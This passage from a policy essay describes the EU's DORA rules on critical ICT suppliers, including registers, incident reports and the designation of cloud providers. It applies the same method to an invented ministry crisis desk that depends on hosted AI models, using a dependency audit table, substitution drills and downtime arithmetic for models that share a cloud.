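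The overseer has even less power over suppliers based outside the EU. Financial firms can keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months. But inspectors can visit its premises abroad only if the company consents and the foreign government does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control regulators will have over American cloud companies, even where the list includes their European subsidiaries.

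### The first registers

Firms found the register difficult to fill in. Almost 1,000 took part in a trial run in 2024, according to Finadium's *ESAs report 6.5% data quality pass rate after DORA dry run*. The European Banking Authority reported in workshop slides (EBA, 2024) that 6.5 percent of the registers passed all 116 data checks, and that half of the others failed fewer than five. It considered this encouraging. The checks concerned data quality, so a firm could pass them all and still have misjudged how easily it could replace a supplier.

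Supervisors collected the first real registers in April and May 2025 (Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*). They used the registers to assess which suppliers were critical, heard the companies' replies, and published a list of 19 on November 18 (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the procedure). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the list includes cloud, data center and network companies as well as makers of specialized financial technology. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it, as expected. The registers are more useful for finding indirect dependence, such as a cloud company at rank 3 behind several apparently unrelated services.

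Spending gives a rough idea of supplier concentration. *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk*, an article by the software vendor Mitratech, cites a European Central Bank (ECB) finding that more than 30 percent of large banks' outsourcing budgets went to ten suppliers, most of them based outside the EU. Spending figures exclude free components such as LiteLLM.

DORA also requires firms to report major incidents. The first annual report found that third parties caused a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026). One breakdown at a shared supplier can produce reports from dozens of firms, as Mitratech points out, so the number of separate supplier breakdowns must be smaller than the number of reports suggests, and each one affects more firms. Only 10 percent of the incidents were related to cybersecurity, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. EconoTimes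 reports in *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside supplier.

Firms averaged 0.18 major incidents each, which the supervisors do not regard as a sign of weakness, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At that rate, a typical firm would have one every five or six years. That is good for customers, but few firms get much practice at coping with a serious failure unless they run their own exercises.

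### Where hosted AI models fit

The register form sorts services into 19 types, none of which is for AI models. A bank would presumably enter a hosted model as a cloud service, the same type as its email and expense software. A supervisor who wanted to know how many banks depend on language models would have to search for the developers by name.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 19 critical suppliers. But officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, said AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA allows a supplier to apply for designation, and a company might accept the inspections and fees because banks would find a supervised supplier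 easier to approve.

Supervisors are already asking banks about their use of AI, without waiting for designation. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that eurozone banks have to map where they use AI, including through outside suppliers, so that they can switch it off and restart it safely. American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-built technology and how they would shut down an AI agent. The regulators' concern is that the AI might misbehave, not that its supplier might withdraw it, but a bank with a working substitute for a model is prepared for both.

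### An audit of the crisis desk

DORA does not apply to a foreign ministry, but the invented crisis desk can borrow its method and add the replacement times it leaves out. Staff would first decide how long each task could stop during an evacuation. They would then list each task's supplier and that supplier's own suppliers, and measure how long it takes to replace them. The desk has a gap to close wherever replacement takes longer than the task can stop.

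The figures below are invented too. The hosted model has two rows because the desk uses it for two tasks, one much harder than the other.

| Dependency | Supplier | Supplier's suppliers | Tolerable outage | Replacement time | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery feed | American satellite company | Cloud A | 12 hours | 6 weeks | **Yes** |
| News archive | Local publisher | News agencies, Cloud B | 1 day | 4 hours | No |
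| Hosted model, for short summaries | American AI company | Cloud A | 1 hour | 20 minutes | No |
| Hosted model, for weighing conflicting reports | American AI company | Cloud A | 6 hours | 4 months | **Yes** |
| Fallback model | Harbor Software | Alibaba, maker of the parent model | 3 days | 3 weeks | **Yes** |
| Routing package | Volunteer programmers | PyPI, authors of other packages | 1 hour | 2 days | **Yes** |

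The news archive passes because officers can search the agencies' public websites by hand for a few days. The fallback model can take over short summaries within 20 minutes, but in this example staff have found it unreliable when reports contradict each other. The desk would have to buy and test another model to handle those reports. Four months is optimistic compared with the Pentagon's roughly seven, though the desk has far less software to adapt.

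The ministry might have to stop using the fallback model if researchers found a backdoor in the model it was derived from. It could tolerate three days without a fallback, but testing a new one would take three weeks. Rebuilding the machine and replacing every key after a malicious update to the routing package would take two days.

Checking the rows one at a time is not enough, because the 20 minutes for short summaries holds only if the routing package still works. The staff should go through the table again, cross out one supplier at a time wherever it appears, and see which tasks stop. Losing the package stops both uses of the hosted model and the fallback. Losing Cloud A stops both the imagery and the hosted model.

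Some of the gaps are cheap to close. A short program that connects directly to the fallback model, kept on a separate machine, would restore summaries within minutes if the package failed. A second downloaded model with a different parent, tested in advance, would cover the loss of the first. A second imagery contract costs more, and the desk would need to order pictures through it regularly to be sure its own software could read them. Weighing conflicting reports is the hardest case. Officers who had practiced doing it by hand might manage for a week, which is far short of four months, so the desk needs a second capable model ready for use.

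A bank's register would probably leave out the routing package, because the register covers contracts and the package is a free download without one. DORA's possible tests include analysis of open-source software, so a bank should find the package that way. A ministry would do better to keep a single list of everything it uses, with or without a contract.

### Measuring replacement time

An estimate of replacement time is a guess until someone tries the replacement. In a substitution drill, staff block the hosted model's address without warning the officers on duty, then give them questions from a past crisis whose answers are now known. The staff record the time to the first usable answer, the time to return to the normal workload, and the number of wrong answers. They should also practice switching back, because the two systems may hold different files by then.

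The drill should remove everything the supplier could remove. If an AI company closes the ministry's account, the officers may also lose their saved instructions and their access to technical support. A drill on a weekday morning, with the programmers in the building, would underestimate how long recovery takes after a cutoff at night. The result also goes out of date whenever either model changes, so a yearly drill gives little information about a system whose models change every few months.

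### Two models on one cloud

Suppose the desk buys a second hosted model, and each model is down 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or less than an hour a year.

Now suppose that both run on Cloud A, which itself fails 0.5 percent of the time. Let *p* be the chance that a model is down through a fault of its own and *c* the chance that the cloud is down. The desk has neither model when the cloud is down, or when the cloud is up and both models happen to fail:

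c + (1 − c)p² = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

The figure is now about 0.51 percent, some fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the cloud. The same arithmetic shows what the desk should spend its money on:

| Arrangement | No model available | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, no shared cloud and no cloud failures | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two models on one cloud | 0.51% | 45 |
| Three models on one cloud | 0.50% | 44 |
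| Two models on separate clouds, each down 0.5% of the time | 0.02% | 2 |

Adding a third model on the same cloud saves the desk about an hour a year, while moving the second model to another cloud saves 43 hours. This is why regulators look beyond the number of contracts a firm has signed. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes the pressure on clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and guarantee their trades, to spread their business across cloud vendors.

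### Why the sum leaves out a deliberate cutoff

The calculation works for accidents because they happen at a fairly steady rate, regardless of the customer's situation. But a government or company decides to cut someone off, usually in response to events. An average over many quiet years would not have predicted that Ukraine would lose its American satellite images when they were most valuable, while the United States was pressing it to negotiate.

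Average downtime can also understate the harm of a cutoff because it ignores when the cutoff happens. Five days without service once in ten years is 0.14 percent of the time, less than a third of the cloud's accidental downtime in the example. But if those five days coincide with a five-day evacuation, the desk has no service throughout the evacuation.

The suppliers' failures are also not independent. Running the second and third models on separate clouds protects the desk well against a power failure, but one sanctions order could remove all of the models if the companies are American. In the audit, the satellite company and the AI company are both American, so the desk could lose its satellite pictures and its best model on the same day in a dispute with Washington. It would keep the news archive, the fallback model and its installed copy of the routing package.

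For each government or company that could plausibly refuse to serve it, the desk can ask what it would have left after a refusal, without estimating the probability of one. This includes the desk's own government, which might ban a supplier as the Pentagon did. DORA's register already contains the headquarters and parent companies needed for this search. The transition period that DORA requires in contracts would help less, because sanctions would override it.

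### Transfer to defense and government

A complete register of a military system's suppliers would be valuable to an enemy because it would show which small company to attack. DORA's drafters saw a similar danger in a proposed central EU hub for incident reports, and told supervisors to weigh the risk of keeping sensitive information in one place. Dividing a register among several offices would make it less valuable to a spy, but then no office could see that two systems rely on the same cloud. A small team with security clearance would have to hold the whole register on a machine with no outside connection. Some suppliers would also have to reveal their subcontractors to a customer that can't tell them what the service is for.

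Governments often have fewer suppliers to choose from than banks. A bank can state on the DORA form that it has no real alternative to a supplier, though doing so does not give it one. For a classified network, the only realistic substitute may be an older model or more people reading reports. A large country can pay a second company to qualify as a supplier, but a ministry in a mid-sized country has little influence over a foreign AI developer. Even the EU needs that developer's consent to inspect its offices abroad.

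Keeping a substitute ready costs money every year, even if nobody ever uses it, because staff must retest it after each important change. The audit helps limit this cost to flagged tasks. Ministries in friendly countries could also share the testing, as DORA allows banks to do. But they would have to reveal some of their dependencies to each other, and if they all chose the same substitute, they would depend on one supplier again.

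Banks have an outside supervisor who can punish them for a bad exit plan, but a ministry usually checks its own. A national audit office with cleared staff could fill that role for ministries. Without outside supervision, busy staff are likely to postpone the drill before their other work.

Finance offers some evidence of how firms cope when they have to leave a supplier or lose one, though the best-known cases fell outside DORA. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its accounts off a system run by its former owner, Lloyds. TSB had chosen the date and prepared for years, yet up to 1.9 million customers could not use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. When criminals disabled software from ION in January 2023, banks and brokers went back to processing derivatives trades by hand. They kept working, but so slowly that the American derivatives regulator had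 to postpone its weekly figures on traders' positions.

The most encouraging case is UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the fund's private cloud, including the copy meant to protect against the failure of one location. UniSuper had kept backups with a different company, and its members' savings were safe. But members could not log in for about a week, longer than the crisis desk could tolerate.

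DORA's registers will not show whether exit plans have improved since then, because firms record only whether a plan exists. Supervisors could find out by adding two fields to the form, for the date of the last full drill and how many hours it took.
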